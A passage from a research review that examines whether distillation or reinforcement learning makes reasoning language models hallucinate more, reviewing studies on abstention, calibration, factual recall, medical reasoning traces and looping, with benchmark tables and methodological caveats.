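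Zeng and colleagues tested this with two students from other training runs, both of which had started from chat models. OpenThinker2-32B declined 43 questions, while the chat model of its size declined 2,492. DeepSeek's R1-Distill-Llama-70B declined 78, compared with 1,107 for the chat model of its size. This suggests that distillation on reasoning traces can almost eliminate a model's existing tendency to decline questions. The researchers did not apply RL to these two students, and hallucination rates can't be calculated from the abstention counts alone.

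The prompt may have contributed to the gap, because it asked every model for its "best guess" and a confidence score, and a model that follows instructions closely would guess. The chat models still declined many questions when given the same prompt, so the prompt cannot explain the whole gap, but the gap could be smaller if the prompt gave models the option to decline.

These results also confirm that the measured change in accuracy depends on which model the distilled model is compared with. On SimpleQA, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B appears to have gained accuracy compared with the chat model, which scored 5.3 percent, but to have lost accuracy compared with Yao and colleagues' base model, which scored 9.7 percent. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) found a similar difference in *The Alignment Paradox*. Across five pairs of base and chat models from the Mistral, Qwen and Llama families, the base models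 were 8 to 11 points more accurate than the chat models on TriviaQA and PopQA, two sets of short factual questions.

### DeepSeek-V3 and R1

R1 was 8 points more accurate than V3 on SimpleQA, but their hallucination rates were nearly equal because R1 declined far fewer questions. On questions that both models attempted, R1 got 34.6 percent right and V3 got 27.5 percent, so R1 gave about 310 fewer wrong answers. R1 also attempted at least 400 questions that V3 declined. It got 11.4 percent of these right, and its wrong answers to the rest roughly cancelled the improvement on the shared questions.

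This supports the earlier suggestion that Yao and colleagues' results conflict with Li and Ng's because R1 attempts questions that V3 declines. Zeng and colleagues did not run TruthfulQA, so their results don't show whether R1 also declined less often on that benchmark.

As before, the comparison cannot show how much of the difference comes from RL, because R1 and V3 also had different SFT data.

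### Stated confidence

RL did change the confidence that the students stated. The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE), where lower is better.

| Benchmark and size | Chat | Distilled | Distilled, then RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA, 14B | 0.625 | 0.719 | 0.705 |
| SimpleQA, 32B | 0.623 | 0.702 | 0.624 |
| FreshQA, 14B | 0.436 | 0.523 | 0.514 |
| FreshQA, 32B | 0.438 | 0.483 | 0.442 |

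Zeng and colleagues describe calibration on factual questions as "U-shaped", meaning that distillation makes it worse and RL partly restores it. On these two benchmarks, calibration recovered almost completely at 32 billion parameters but only slightly at 14 billion. But on mathematics and science questions, both distillation and RL improved calibration. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, ECE at 32 billion parameters fell from 0.411 for the chat model to 0.217 after distillation and 0.174 after RL.

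The recovery at 32 billion parameters came from a drop in stated confidence, since both models answered about 7 percent of SimpleQA questions correctly. When a model is overconfident at every level of confidence, its ECE equals its average confidence minus its accuracy. On that assumption, average confidence was about 78 percent for the distilled model and about 69 percent for the RL-trained model, so even the lower figure would badly mislead a user.

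RL also did not help the model distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. Zeng and colleagues measured this with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Chance is 0.5. On SimpleQA, the 32-billion-parameter student scored 0.611 before RL and 0.615 after it.

The result also depends on how the model gives its confidence. In another version of the test, the model answered and then rated its answer in a second turn. With this method, the 32-billion-parameter chat model had an ECE of 0.506 on SimpleQA, compared with 0.725 for the distilled model and 0.656 after RL, so RL reversed only about a third of the increase. R1 was also no longer better calibrated than V3, with an ECE of 0.551 against V3's 0.500.

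Large-scale RL does not prevent overconfidence. *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (Mei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested DeepSeek-R1, OpenAI's o3-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking on five benchmarks, including SimpleQA. The models' stated confidence in wrong answers often exceeded 85 percent. Longer reasoning raised their stated confidence further, especially on the questions they got wrong.

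### What the two pairs leave open

The two pairs compare each student with itself, which avoids most of the problems with comparing released models. However, they test only RL that rewards correct solutions to mathematics or programming problems, and such rewards do not encourage a model to say "I don't know". The results show that this training does not restore abstention, but not what RL with a reward for factual accuracy would do.

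The comparison also covers only two pairs, which differ in size, developer and subject, so any difference between them could have several causes. In the 32-billion-parameter pair, Skywork had RL on mathematics, yet its accuracy on the AIME competition problems in this test was 51.3 percent, down from 65.7 percent before RL. Its accuracy on the logic puzzles in LiveBench, a general benchmark, rose from 73.3 to 84.7 percent, so the training did improve some reasoning. The low AIME score may come from the prompt or the token limit, which could also have affected its factual answers.

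### DeepSeek-R1's checkpoints

DeepSeek applied RL to a much larger model and measured accuracy after each stage. The revised version of the *DeepSeek-R1* paper gives scores for R1-Zero, three intermediate checkpoints (Dev1, Dev2 and Dev3) and the finished R1. The table shows percentage accuracy on SimpleQA and its Chinese counterpart.

| Model | Most recent training | SimpleQA | Chinese SimpleQA |
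|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | RL on the base model | 30.3 | 66.4 |
| Dev1 | SFT on a few thousand traces | 17.8 | 58.8 |
| Dev2 | RL on Dev1 | 28.2 | 64.2 |
| Dev3 | SFT on about 800,000 examples | 24.9 | 66.9 |
| R1 | RL on Dev3 | 30.1 | 63.7 |

DeepSeek made Dev3 by applying SFT to the base model, not to Dev2, so Dev3 had no RL of its own. It learned from the same examples as the six distilled students, which makes it in effect a distillation-only model with 671 billion parameters. Comparing Dev3 with R1 is therefore close to the comparison this report is about.

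RL raised Dev3's accuracy on SimpleQA by 5.2 points, about five standard errors. These scores don't separate wrong answers from abstentions. DeepSeek's smaller distilled models declined about 2 percent of questions, as did R1. If Dev3 declined just as rarely before RL, then RL lowered its hallucination rate on SimpleQA from about 73 percent to about 68 percent. If it declined more than about 7 percent, the rate did not fall.

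Accuracy on the Chinese questions instead fell by 3.2 points in the same stage. The final RL stage also rewarded harmless responses, so R1 may have learned to refuse some of these questions. In that case, its lower accuracy would not mean it gave more false answers.

The earlier pair, Dev1 and Dev2, had a larger gain on SimpleQA, of 10.4 points. Part of this was probably recovery from a weak start. Dev1's small SFT dataset had also left it far behind R1-Zero on AIME (59.0 percent against 77.9), and RL then improved its results in most subjects. Even so, the gain shows that RL on reasoning problems can improve factual recall without rewarding it.

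R1-Zero's score is also surprising, because Yao and colleagues' RL-only models had lost the most accuracy. R1-Zero also had no SFT, but it did as well on SimpleQA as the finished R1. The other RL-only models had at most 32 billion parameters, so size may explain the difference. R1-Zero also had a different base model and RL procedure, and the results don't separate these explanations.

### Olmo 3 Think

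The Allen Institute for AI released its Olmo 3 Think models with the checkpoint and data from every stage of training. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) first fine-tuned base models of 7 and 32 billion parameters on about 2.3 million examples, with traces mainly from QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. The resulting supervised fine-tuning (SFT) checkpoints are distillation-only models.

The second stage was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour the better of two responses. The better response in each pair came from Qwen3-32B and the worse from the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B. The third stage was RL on mathematics, code, instruction following and general chat. This stage used about 105,000 prompts for the 7-billion-parameter model, according to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026). The table gives percentage accuracy on PopQA.

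| Checkpoint | 7B | 32B |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 20.8 | 33.1 |
| SFT, then DPO | 24.7 | 37.0 |
| SFT, DPO, then RL | 23.7 | 31.9 |
| The same, with longer RL | | 30.9 |

DPO raised PopQA accuracy by 3.9 points for both the 7-billion-parameter and 32-billion-parameter models. RL then lowered it by 1.0 point for the smaller model and 5.1 for the larger, leaving the smaller model 2.9 points above its distillation-only checkpoint and the larger one 1.2 points below. Extending the larger model's RL from 750 to 2,300 steps lowered its PopQA accuracy by another point but raised its 2025 AIME score by 5.6 points. When Ettinger and colleagues repeated the PopQA test on the same models, scores varied by only about 0.16 points, so chance variation in the test is unlikely to explain these changes. A second training run might still have given different results.

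The longer RL also raised the 32-billion-parameter model's average score on safety tests from 68.8 to 83.6, which may mean it refused more requests. If it also declined more factual questions, its accuracy could have fallen without it giving more false answers.

The scoring method adds another uncertainty, because it removes only the reasoning trace and counts a response as correct if the remaining text contains the reference answer, so a response that names several candidates can pass. If DPO made the final answers longer, some of its gain could come from extra guesses, and some of the loss after RL could come from shorter answers.

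The DPO stage also makes it harder to attribute the overall change to RL. Huang and colleagues tracked the confidence of a version of Llama-3.1-8B through SFT, DPO and RL, measured by the probability of the tokens it generated. SFT concentrated probability on fewer tokens, and DPO then widened the lead of the most likely token, even when it was wrong. This was a chat model without long reasoning traces, but the result suggests that DPO can increase confidence in false answers before RL begins. Comparing the DPO and RL checkpoints avoids this problem, and in Olmo 3, accuracy is lower after RL than after DPO at both sizes.

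### Phi-4-reasoning

Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning and Phi-4-reasoning-plus are another such pair, with a different teacher. Abdin, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) made Phi-4-reasoning by fine-tuning the 14-billion-parameter chat model Phi-4 on more than 1.4 million examples from OpenAI's o3-mini (*Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report*). They then trained that model for 90 steps of RL on about 6,000 mathematics problems to make Phi-4-reasoning-plus.

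They tested factual recall with Kitab, in which models list books that meet given criteria, such as everything Isabel Allende wrote between 2000 and 2010. Precision is the share of the listed books that are correct, and recall is the share of the correct books that the model lists. The table gives the results when models had no supporting documents. Its last row is calculated from the other two and is approximate, because the published figures are averages over many queries.

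| | Phi-4 | Phi-4-reasoning | Phi-4-reasoning-plus | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Chat | Distilled | Distilled, then RL | Teacher |
| Precision | 19.3% | 23.2% | 27.6% | 37.9% |
| Recall | 8.2% | 4.9% | 6.3% | 4.2% |
| False titles for every 100 correct titles in existence | 34 | 16 | 17 | 7 |

Distillation roughly halved the number of false titles, but the model also found fewer correct ones. RL then barely changed the number of false titles and recovered some of the correct ones. The comparison between the two reasoning models is more reliable than the comparison with the chat model, Phi-4, because Abdin and colleagues ran both reasoning models at a temperature of 0.8 but ran Phi-4 at zero.

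The fall in false titles after distillation contrasts with the results for DeepSeek's students. The test format may be one reason, because a model can avoid a false statement on SimpleQA only by declining, but on Kitab it can also write a shorter list. The training data may be another, since the teacher, o3-mini, lists few books itself and Phi-4-reasoning moved towards it on both measures. Abdin and colleagues also had o3-mini write some of the training responses under safety guidelines that covered disclaimers and the limits of its knowledge.

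The RL stage is unlikely to have taught Phi-4-reasoning-plus to say that it doesn't know an answer. A very short wrong answer received an accuracy score close to −1, while a wrong answer of more than about 3,700 tokens received −0.5. A brief "I don't know" would have counted as a short wrong answer and scored worse than a long wrong one. Precision on Kitab still rose by 4.4 points after RL, so a reward that discourages abstention does not always make a model's factual answers less accurate.

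## Training experiments that hold the data fixed

Released models differ in their data as well as their training method. Experiments can remove the difference in data by training copies of one model on the same questions with different methods, then testing every copy on the same new questions. Several teams did this in 2025 and 2026. RL usually improved factual recall more than SFT did, but most of the experiments measured only accuracy, and several used SFT on short reference answers instead of a teacher's reasoning traces.

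### Training on rare facts, testing on common ones

In *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs*, Zhang, Kaniselvan and colleagues (2025) asked whether RL helps a model recall facts it has stored but can't normally produce. (The figures here come from their September 2026 revision.) They took 5,000 questions from PopQA and counted how often each question's subject appears near its answer in Dolma, an open collection of pretraining text. They treated facts with a count of zero as never seen by the model, and facts with a count above 100 as seen often. The counts are only a proxy, because Dolma is not the text Alibaba used to train its Qwen models.

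They then kept the questions that Qwen3-8B-Instruct got wrong in three attempts. This left 731 rare facts for training and 208 common facts for testing. The two sets share no relations. The training questions ask for directors, screenwriters, genres, producers and authors, while the test questions ask mostly for composers, parents and capitals. A model therefore can't do better on the test by memorising the training facts or by learning what the answers to one type of question usually look like.

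Zhang and colleagues trained copies of the model in six ways. SFT trained it on the reference answers. In self-training, which they call rejection-sampling fine-tuning, the model answers each question several times and is then trained only on its correct answers. GRPO, the RL method DeepSeek used for R1, also makes below-average answers less likely. The versions of self-training and GRPO differ in how often the model produces new answers to learn from.

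| Method | What the model learns from | Test questions recalled |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | Reference answers | 0.96% (2 of 208) |
| Self-training, one round | Its own right answers, sampled once before training | 2.40% (5) |
| Self-training, repeated | Its own right answers, sampled again for every batch | 9.62% (20) |
| GRPO, stale samples | Its own right and wrong answers, sampled once before training | 3.37% (7) |
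| GRPO, refreshed each epoch | The same, sampled again for each pass over the questions | 7.69% (16) |
| GRPO, fresh samples | The same, sampled again before every update | 10.1% (21) |

The original model scores zero by construction.

Repeated self-training and GRPO with fresh samples both use the model's current answers, but only GRPO penalises wrong ones. Their scores differed by one question, or 0.5 points (95 percent interval −3.9 to 4.8). Using fresh samples made a much larger difference. Repeating the self-training added 7.2 points (3.4 to 11.5), and replacing stale samples with fresh ones in GRPO added 6.7 (2.9 to 11.1). GRPO with stale samples also penalises wrong answers, but it did little better than one round of self-training. The gain therefore seems to come from repeatedly training on the model's own current outputs.

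A likely reason is that the model learns during training to answer questions it failed at the start. With fresh sampling, those new correct answers become training examples, whereas a fixed set of examples can't grow this way.

Distillation also uses a fixed set of examples, written by another model. But the SFT in this experiment supplied only a few words of answer and no long trace, so the 0.96 percent is not an estimate of what distillation would achieve. Traces can teach a model things that answers alone do not. *From Evidence to Judgment* (2025) compares SFT with and without traces on questions with conflicting evidence. With traces, the share of a model's refusals that were appropriate was about 19 points higher for both Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B.

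The comparison may also slightly favor RL, because Zhang and colleagues chose the learning rate in trial runs of RL and used the same rate for SFT, which might have done better with a different one. Still, they found a similar gap with the larger Qwen3-30B-A3B, where RL recovered 7.05 percent of the test facts and SFT 0.64 percent.

The experiment measures recall, not hallucination. Even the best copy failed on 187 of the 208 questions, and the results don't show how many of those failures were false answers rather than abstentions. The reward counted a response as right if an accepted answer appeared anywhere in it. If the final test used the same check, a response that listed several candidates could pass.

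Training a model on its own outputs can also teach it false statements, because a trace can reach the right answer through a false statement. *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (2026) tested whether this happens when models train on their own correct traces. On one set of 39 questions, the number of times the model chose the true answer fell from 27 to 15 after one pass of training, while the number of times it chose its own earlier false statement rose from 8 to 14.

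### RL aimed directly at recall

Zhang and colleagues trained on facts that they had picked for being hard to recall. Two other teams applied RL to ordinary factual questions.

In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, Ma and Hewitt (2026) trained GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, on TriviaQA. The model reasoned before each answer. An answer that exactly matched the reference earned a reward of 1, a longer answer that contained the reference earned 0.5, and any other answer earned 0.

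Accuracy on new TriviaQA questions rose from 60.1 to 70.0 percent. It also rose by 4.2 points on Natural Questions (real Google searches), 2.1 on HotpotQA (questions that combine two or more facts) and 3.0 on StrategyQA (yes-or-no questions). The 0.6-point rise on SimpleQA was not statistically significant. Ma and Hewitt also fine-tuned another copy of the original model on its own correct traces. It reached 63.8 percent on TriviaQA, so one round of imitation gave a little over a third of the gain from RL. This agrees with Zhang and colleagues' result, and here the imitated examples did include reasoning.

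The reasoning did not visibly improve. Traces grew from an average of 94 tokens to 107, and where RL had corrected an answer, the trained model often just produced the right answer earlier.

RL can improve recall without any reasoning. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) told three chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters to answer immediately with a single name or phrase. They trained separate copies on each of four benchmarks and removed every test question that asked for a fact in the training set. The table gives percentage accuracy, averaged here over the three models.

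| Method | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | PopQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 55.9 | 24.8 | 20.5 | 4.4 |
| SFT on reference answers | 57.3 | 26.2 | 25.8 | 4.4 |
| Repeated self-training | 59.5 | 29.7 | 24.9 | 4.4 |
| DPO | 57.5 | 25.5 | 21.2 | 4.4 |
| RL | 65.2 | 39.1 | 27.1 | 4.3 |

RL did best on every benchmark except SimpleQA, where no method helped. The models got so few SimpleQA questions right that RL rarely had a correct answer to reward. On PopQA, SFT produced most of the gain that RL did. Yang and colleagues split PopQA at random, so the training and test questions cover the same relations. This overlap may explain why SFT helped there but not in Zhang and colleagues' experiment.

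RL seems to have made stored answers easier to retrieve rather than adding new facts. After RL, one or two attempts at a question produced a right answer about as often as 16 or 32 attempts had before. With 256 attempts, the model's results before and after RL were much closer. The most useful training questions were those the model had failed in all 128 attempts before training. They made up about 18 percent of the data, and RL on them alone gave 83 percent of the gain from RL on all the data. Right answers to some of these questions appeared during training and RL then made them more likely, which supports the explanation of why fresh samples matter.

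Yang and colleagues disagree with Zhang and colleagues about penalties, concluding that a model also needs negative feedback on its wrong answers. They base this on repeated self-training, which gained only 5 points on Natural Questions, compared with 14 for RL. But their self-training took new samples only after each full pass over the training questions, while Zhang and colleagues took them for every batch, so some of the gap could come from training on older samples. Zhang and colleagues' test was small enough that it could have missed a moderate benefit from penalties. The dispute matters little for distillation, which uses neither fresh samples from the student nor penalties for its mistakes.

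The gains in *Beyond Reasoning* may be somewhat inflated. In a check against human graders, the judge model never accepted a wrong answer, but it rejected some right ones. Of 100 answers from before RL, the human graders accepted 56 and the judge 45. Of 100 from after RL, they accepted 64 and the judge 59. Accuracy therefore rose by 14 points according to the judge but by 8 according to the human graders. The samples are small, but part of the measured gain may come from clearer answers rather than more correct ones.

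### Counting wrong answers

None of these recall experiments reports abstentions, so a gain in accuracy could hide a rise in hallucination.

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained two chat models by SFT on reference answers and by RL with a reward that depended only on correctness. The table gives average results on four sets of factual questions, answered without supporting documents. The share of questions the models declined to answer is what remains after the other two shares.

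| Model and training | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 22.7% | 61.4% | 15.9% |
| After SFT | 21.3% | 78.7% | 0.0% |
| After RL | 28.6% | 70.6% | 0.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| After SFT | 24.8% | 75.2% | 0.0% |
| After RL | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0.0% |

Both methods almost eliminated abstention. RL raised the hallucination rate by 9 to 10 points and SFT raised it by 17 to 22, but RL also made both models more accurate.

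When the models could consult retrieved documents, SFT still raised both models' hallucination rates. RL raised Qwen's from 46.5 to 50.1 percent but lowered Llama's from 54.1 to 47.7. In every case the RL-trained copy gave fewer wrong answers than the SFT copy.

Of these experiments, this one comes closest to directly measuring hallucination under the two methods, but its SFT again used short answers. In a comparison closer to distillation, Wei, Yang and colleagues also fine-tuned each model on its own reasoning traces. For questions that a model had failed in all 256 attempts, they chose a trace that ended in "I don't know". Without documents, the fine-tuned Qwen model declined 28 percent of questions, more than before training, and its hallucination rate fell to 48.4 percent. Llama's abstention rate fell slightly, to 11.5 percent, and its hallucination rate rose to 56.8 percent. Imitating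 traces therefore doesn't have to remove abstention if some of the traces end in "I don't know", but none of the reasoning traces that DeepSeek used for its students did.

### Distillation and RL on the same mathematics problems

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) compared RL with distillation in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* They trained two copies of Qwen3-14B-Base on the same mathematics problems. They trained one copy to imitate correct traces from the larger Qwen3-32B. For the other, they used GRPO with only the final answers as supervision.

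The two copies became similarly good at mathematics. On the 2024 AIME, the base model scored 13.0 percent, the distilled copy 52.0, and the RL copy 55.7. On HaluEval, the distilled copy's score fell from the base model's 35.7 percent to 2.3, while the RL copy's rose to 40.7.

The distilled copy's HaluEval score of 2.3 percent is far below chance, so, as in Li and Ng's tests, most of its responses probably contained no usable choice. The HaluEval scores would otherwise be the strongest evidence in this report that distillation causes hallucination. The distilled copy's score on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions such as a word limit, also fell, from 69.2 to 42.3 percent, while the RL copy stayed at about 70. Distillation on mathematics alone seems to have damaged the model's ability to answer in the requested form.

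Long traces were not the only cause of the damage. A third copy, trained to imitate responses the teacher gave with its reasoning mode turned off, scored 3.3 percent on HaluEval. DeepSeek's 800,000 examples also include general questions and writing tasks, which may protect its students from some of this damage.

### Facts inside medical reasoning

In medicine, unlike mathematics, a teacher's traces are full of facts about the world, and a student can learn them. *KNOWLEDGE or REASONING??* (2025) measures this with a score called the Knowledge Index. GPT-4o splits a reasoning trace into steps, picks out the medical claim in each, looks it up in a collection of textbooks and judges whether the two agree. For a trace of *t* steps,

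$$\text{KI} = \frac{1}{t} \sum_{i=1}^{t} c_i,$$

where *c*ᵢ is 1 if the claim in step *i* agrees with the textbook passage and 0 if it does not. A trace with four sound steps out of five scores 80 percent.

The training data came from about 40,000 medical cases. For SFT, the model imitated a written chain of reasoning for each case. RL used the same cases with only the final answer, and a verifier model scored the model's responses. The table gives the average index on five medical benchmarks.

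| Starting model | Further training | Knowledge Index |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 49.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | RL | 60.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | SFT | 63.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | SFT, then RL | 64.2 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | SFT | 56.5 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | SFT, then RL | 54.3 |

SFT on reasoning traces improved the accuracy of the claims in the model's reasoning more than RL did. This is the clearest case in these experiments of imitation adding factual knowledge. RL also raised the index of this accuracy by about 10 points, although it supplied no reasoning to copy. The paper attributes this to RL steering the model away from lines of reasoning that contain wrong facts. In its example, the SFT model attributes a patient's hearing loss to the wrong chemotherapy drug and misdescribes how that drug works, while the model with added RL identifies the right drug.

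RL after SFT added less than a point on average. On PubMedQA, a set of questions about research abstracts, it raised the base Qwen model's answer accuracy from 71.2 to 78.4 percent but lowered the index from 59.7 to 55.0. Rewarding the final answer can therefore improve answers while making the reasoning less factually accurate. For DeepSeek's distilled model, RL after medical SFT lowered the index and reduced answer accuracy from 38.1 to 31.5 percent. The paper suggests that the medical material conflicted with the model's earlier training on mathematics and code.

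The index is a share of steps, so a longer trace can have a better index and still contain more false claims. GPT-4o, the judge, also generated the reasoning in the SFT data, according to another medical study described below, so it may give higher scores to models that learned from its own text. The paper also reports some gains inconsistently, giving the one from RL alone as 10.5 points in one place and 12.4 in another.

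In the other study, *Disentangling Knowledge and Reasoning in Medical Large Language Models* (2025), Thapa, Wu and colleagues scored only final answers, but they used a classifier to separate questions that mainly test recall from those that need several steps of reasoning. They began with a copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fine-tuned on medical traces from DeepSeek-R1. This model got 60.5 percent of the recall questions right. They then used 7,627 harder questions in two ways. Adding R1's traces for these questions to the SFT data left the score at 60.5 percent, while using the same questions for RL after the original SFT raised it to 63.6 percent. With two other question sets of the same size, the scores were 60.0 and 60.1 percent after the added SFT, and 62.6 and 62.7 percent after RL.

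RL without any SFT did worse, at 59.5 percent, even though it used both the original and the harder questions. Distillation followed by RL did best, as in Yao and colleagues' comparison of released models. However, the RL copies went through an extra training stage, while the SFT copies had the new examples mixed into their only stage.

Thapa and colleagues also varied the SFT examples. The 60.5 percent came from SFT on R1's traces. SFT on only the answers to the same questions gave 52.5 percent, below the 56.9 percent the original model scored when told to reason step by step. With two other datasets, whose shorter traces came from GPT-4o, including the traces made little difference. An experiment that uses answer-only SFT could therefore underestimate how much distillation from a strong reasoning model improves recall.

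### The experiment that is still missing

To find out whether distillation produces more hallucination than RL, someone would have to distil and RL-train the same base model on the same factual questions, and count wrong answers and abstentions separately. No experiment so far has done all of this.

| Experiment | What SFT imitates | Training questions | Wrong answers and abstentions counted |
|---|---|---|---|
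| Zhang and colleagues | Reference answers | Factual | No |
| Ma and Hewitt | The model's own traces | Factual | No |
| Yang and colleagues | Reference answers | Factual | No |
| Wei, Yang and colleagues | Reference answers, or the model's own traces | Factual | Yes |
| Huan and colleagues | A teacher's traces | Mathematics | No |
| *KNOWLEDGE or REASONING??* | A teacher's traces | Medical | No |
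| Thapa and colleagues | A teacher's traces | Medical | No |

The simplest way to fill the gap would be to add two copies to Wei, Yang and colleagues' design, one distilled from a strong reasoning model and one that goes through RL after distillation. The traces would need to be chosen carefully, because the usual filter for correct answers removes every trace in which the teacher's answer is "I don't know". Training one student on filtered traces and another on unfiltered ones would show how much of any increase in hallucination comes from the filter and how much from imitation itself.

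## What the traces and internal states show

The comparisons and experiments so far measure how often models answer wrongly, but not how the errors arise. Several teams have studied this by reading the reasoning traces behind wrong answers, measuring how consistently models repeat an answer, and comparing models' internal states before and after reasoning training. Most of this evidence is correlational, and only a few tests change one thing and measure the effect.

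### Repeated flaws and contradictory answers

Yao and colleagues looked for two faults in the traces of their reasoning models. In *flaw repetition*, the model keeps repeating the same flawed thought, sometimes in different words, until it runs out of tokens. Asked what a character in the television series *House of the Dragon* said about living in fear, DeepMath-Zero wrote the same false quotation over and over and never gave an answer.

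In *think-answer mismatch*, the final answer contradicts the trace. When asked who founded the jazz band Red Hot Peppers, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B tentatively concluded in its trace that it was Freddie Keppard, but its final answer was "Fred Hager". Yao and colleagues give Keppard as the correct answer, but the founder was Jelly Roll Morton, so both names were wrong.

They then had Qwen3-32B check the wrong answers of three models for both faults. The table gives the percentage of wrong answers with each.

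| Model | Training | Repetition, SimpleQA | Mismatch, SimpleQA | Repetition, TriviaQA | Mismatch, TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-Z1-32B | SFT+RL | 5.6 | 1.0 | 5.8 | 1.0 |
| DeepMath-Zero | RL-only | 17.8 | 4.6 | 14.7 | 4.3 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen (7B or 32B) | Distilled | 9.7 | 1.0 | 17.9 | 1.7 |

At most 11 percent of the distilled model's errors on SimpleQA and 20 percent on TriviaQA involve either fault. In their survey, Hu and colleagues describe both as characteristic of hallucination in reasoning models, which is too strong for faults this rare.

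Mismatch is about as rare in the distilled model as in the SFT+RL model, so it can't explain much of a difference between them. Repetition is a better candidate, since it is three times as common in the distilled model on TriviaQA. But it is unclear which distilled model this was, because it is the 32-billion-parameter student in the paper's text and the 7-billion-parameter one in the table. If the table is right, the distilled model was less than a quarter of the size of the SFT+RL model, and size alone could explain the gap.

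A response that repeats itself until the tokens run out also contains no final answer, so it is closer to an abstention than to a hallucination. Such responses are probably too rare to explain R1-Distill-Llama-8B's loss on TriviaQA without a rise in hallucination. For that, the model would have to leave at least 16 of every hundred questions unanswered. If 17.9 percent of its failures were endless repetitions, they would account for only about 9 of every hundred questions.

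The two faults can't fully explain DeepMath-Zero's 20-point drop on TriviaQA. They appear in at most 19 percent of its failures there, or about 12 of every 100 questions, so they account for at most about 12 points even if every affected response would otherwise have been right.

### Why distilled students repeat themselves

*Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied repetition in more detail, on AIME mathematics problems. It counted a response as looping if any sequence of 30 tokens appeared at least 20 times. This is a stricter test than Yao and colleagues', which also counts repetition in different words.

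Smaller models looped more. At low temperature, DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen student looped in 76 percent of its responses and the 32-billion-parameter student in 37 percent. Students also looped more than their teachers. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30 percent of its responses, compared with 4 percent for its teacher, QwQ-32B. The teacher is about twenty times larger, so this comparison does not separate the effect of distillation from that of size either.

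Pipis and colleagues argue that the looping comes from imperfect imitation. If a student had learned its teacher's behaviour exactly, it would loop no more than the teacher does. They explain the gap with a simple model of one step in a trace. Suppose the teacher makes progress with probability 1 − *p* and restates something it has already written with probability *p*. The right way to make progress depends on the problem, and the student can't tell it apart from *n* − 1 similar-looking steps. A student trained to match the teacher's text then gives each of these steps a probability of

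$$\frac{1-p}{n},$$

but still gives restating the full probability *p*, because restating is easy to learn.

With *p* = 0.3 and *n* = 5, the teacher makes progress 70 percent of the time. The student gives each possible way forward a probability of only 14 percent, so restating, at 30 percent, becomes its most likely step. At a temperature of zero the student always takes the most likely step, so it keeps restating the same thing.

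They found a second kind of loop, in which the student does make progress but repeats a mistake. On one divisibility problem, OpenThinker3-1.5B made an error, reached a contradiction, started again and made the same error several times. This is close to what Yao and colleagues call flaw repetition.

The same explanation could apply to factual questions, where the hard step would be recalling a name the student doesn't know and the easy one would be repeating what it has already written. Pipis and colleagues did not test this, though they found that most models looped more on harder problems.

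### "Wait" without a change of mind

Long traces should help a model only if it can abandon a wrong first guess. Zhang and colleagues read 40 wrong answers from R1-Distill-Qwen-32B to see whether a distilled model does this. The questions came from MedConceptsQA, where the model must choose which of four descriptions matches a medical code. The codes form a hierarchy, so a model can work towards the meaning of code 57.95 by recalling that codes from 55 to 59 cover the urinary system and that 57 covers the bladder.

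In 80 percent of the 40 answers, the model wrote "wait" or "alternatively" as if to reconsider, but never left its first guess. It judged the other options by how well they matched that guess. In the remaining 20 percent, it moved between several options and settled on a wrong one. It also often stopped at the first digits of a code or ignored the hierarchy altogether, while DeepSeek-R1 worked through the levels one by one. Zhang and colleagues conclude that distillation teaches the wording of self-correction without the ability to correct. (A later section considers whether students copy this habit from their teachers.)

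The sample is small, with 32 of 40 answers in the larger group, so the 95 percent interval for that share runs from about 65 to 90 percent. Zhang and colleagues also read only wrong answers from one model. The pattern may be just as common in right answers, since a model can also write "wait" and then keep a correct first guess. The researchers didn't count how often QwQ-32B or R1 keeps a wrong first guess, so the 80 percent can't be attributed to distillation.

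The paper's main example is also confusing. The model first guesses that code 00.09 means "other therapeutic ultrasound", which is correct in the ICD-9 classification, so that guess is not what made the response wrong.

*Detection and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports a related pattern inside a 7-billion-parameter R1 model, based on a correct and a hallucinated response to the same question. In the hallucinated response, the later steps drew heavily on earlier wrong steps, as measured by attention, which determines how much each earlier token influences the next one. This could explain why a model rarely recovers from early errors. But it is a correlation, since a trace with early errors has more wrong steps to attend to.

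The scores on MedConceptsQA give some support to Zhang and colleagues' conclusion. The table compares four models derived from Qwen2.5-32B. Each score is the percentage of questions where the model's most common answer in three attempts was right. In the first format, called direct, the model gave only an answer. In the second it added an explanation, and in the third it was told to recall the code's place in the hierarchy before choosing.

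| Model | Training | MedConceptsQA, direct | With explanation | Structured | PopQA, direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | Base | 22.1 | 33.2 | 40.4 | 28.1 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Distilled | 37.5 | 38.0 | 44.7 | 33.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Chat | 37.9 | 47.5 | 46.9 | 30.2 |
| QwQ-32B | Large-scale RL | 48.2 | 51.3 | 50.5 | 38.6 |

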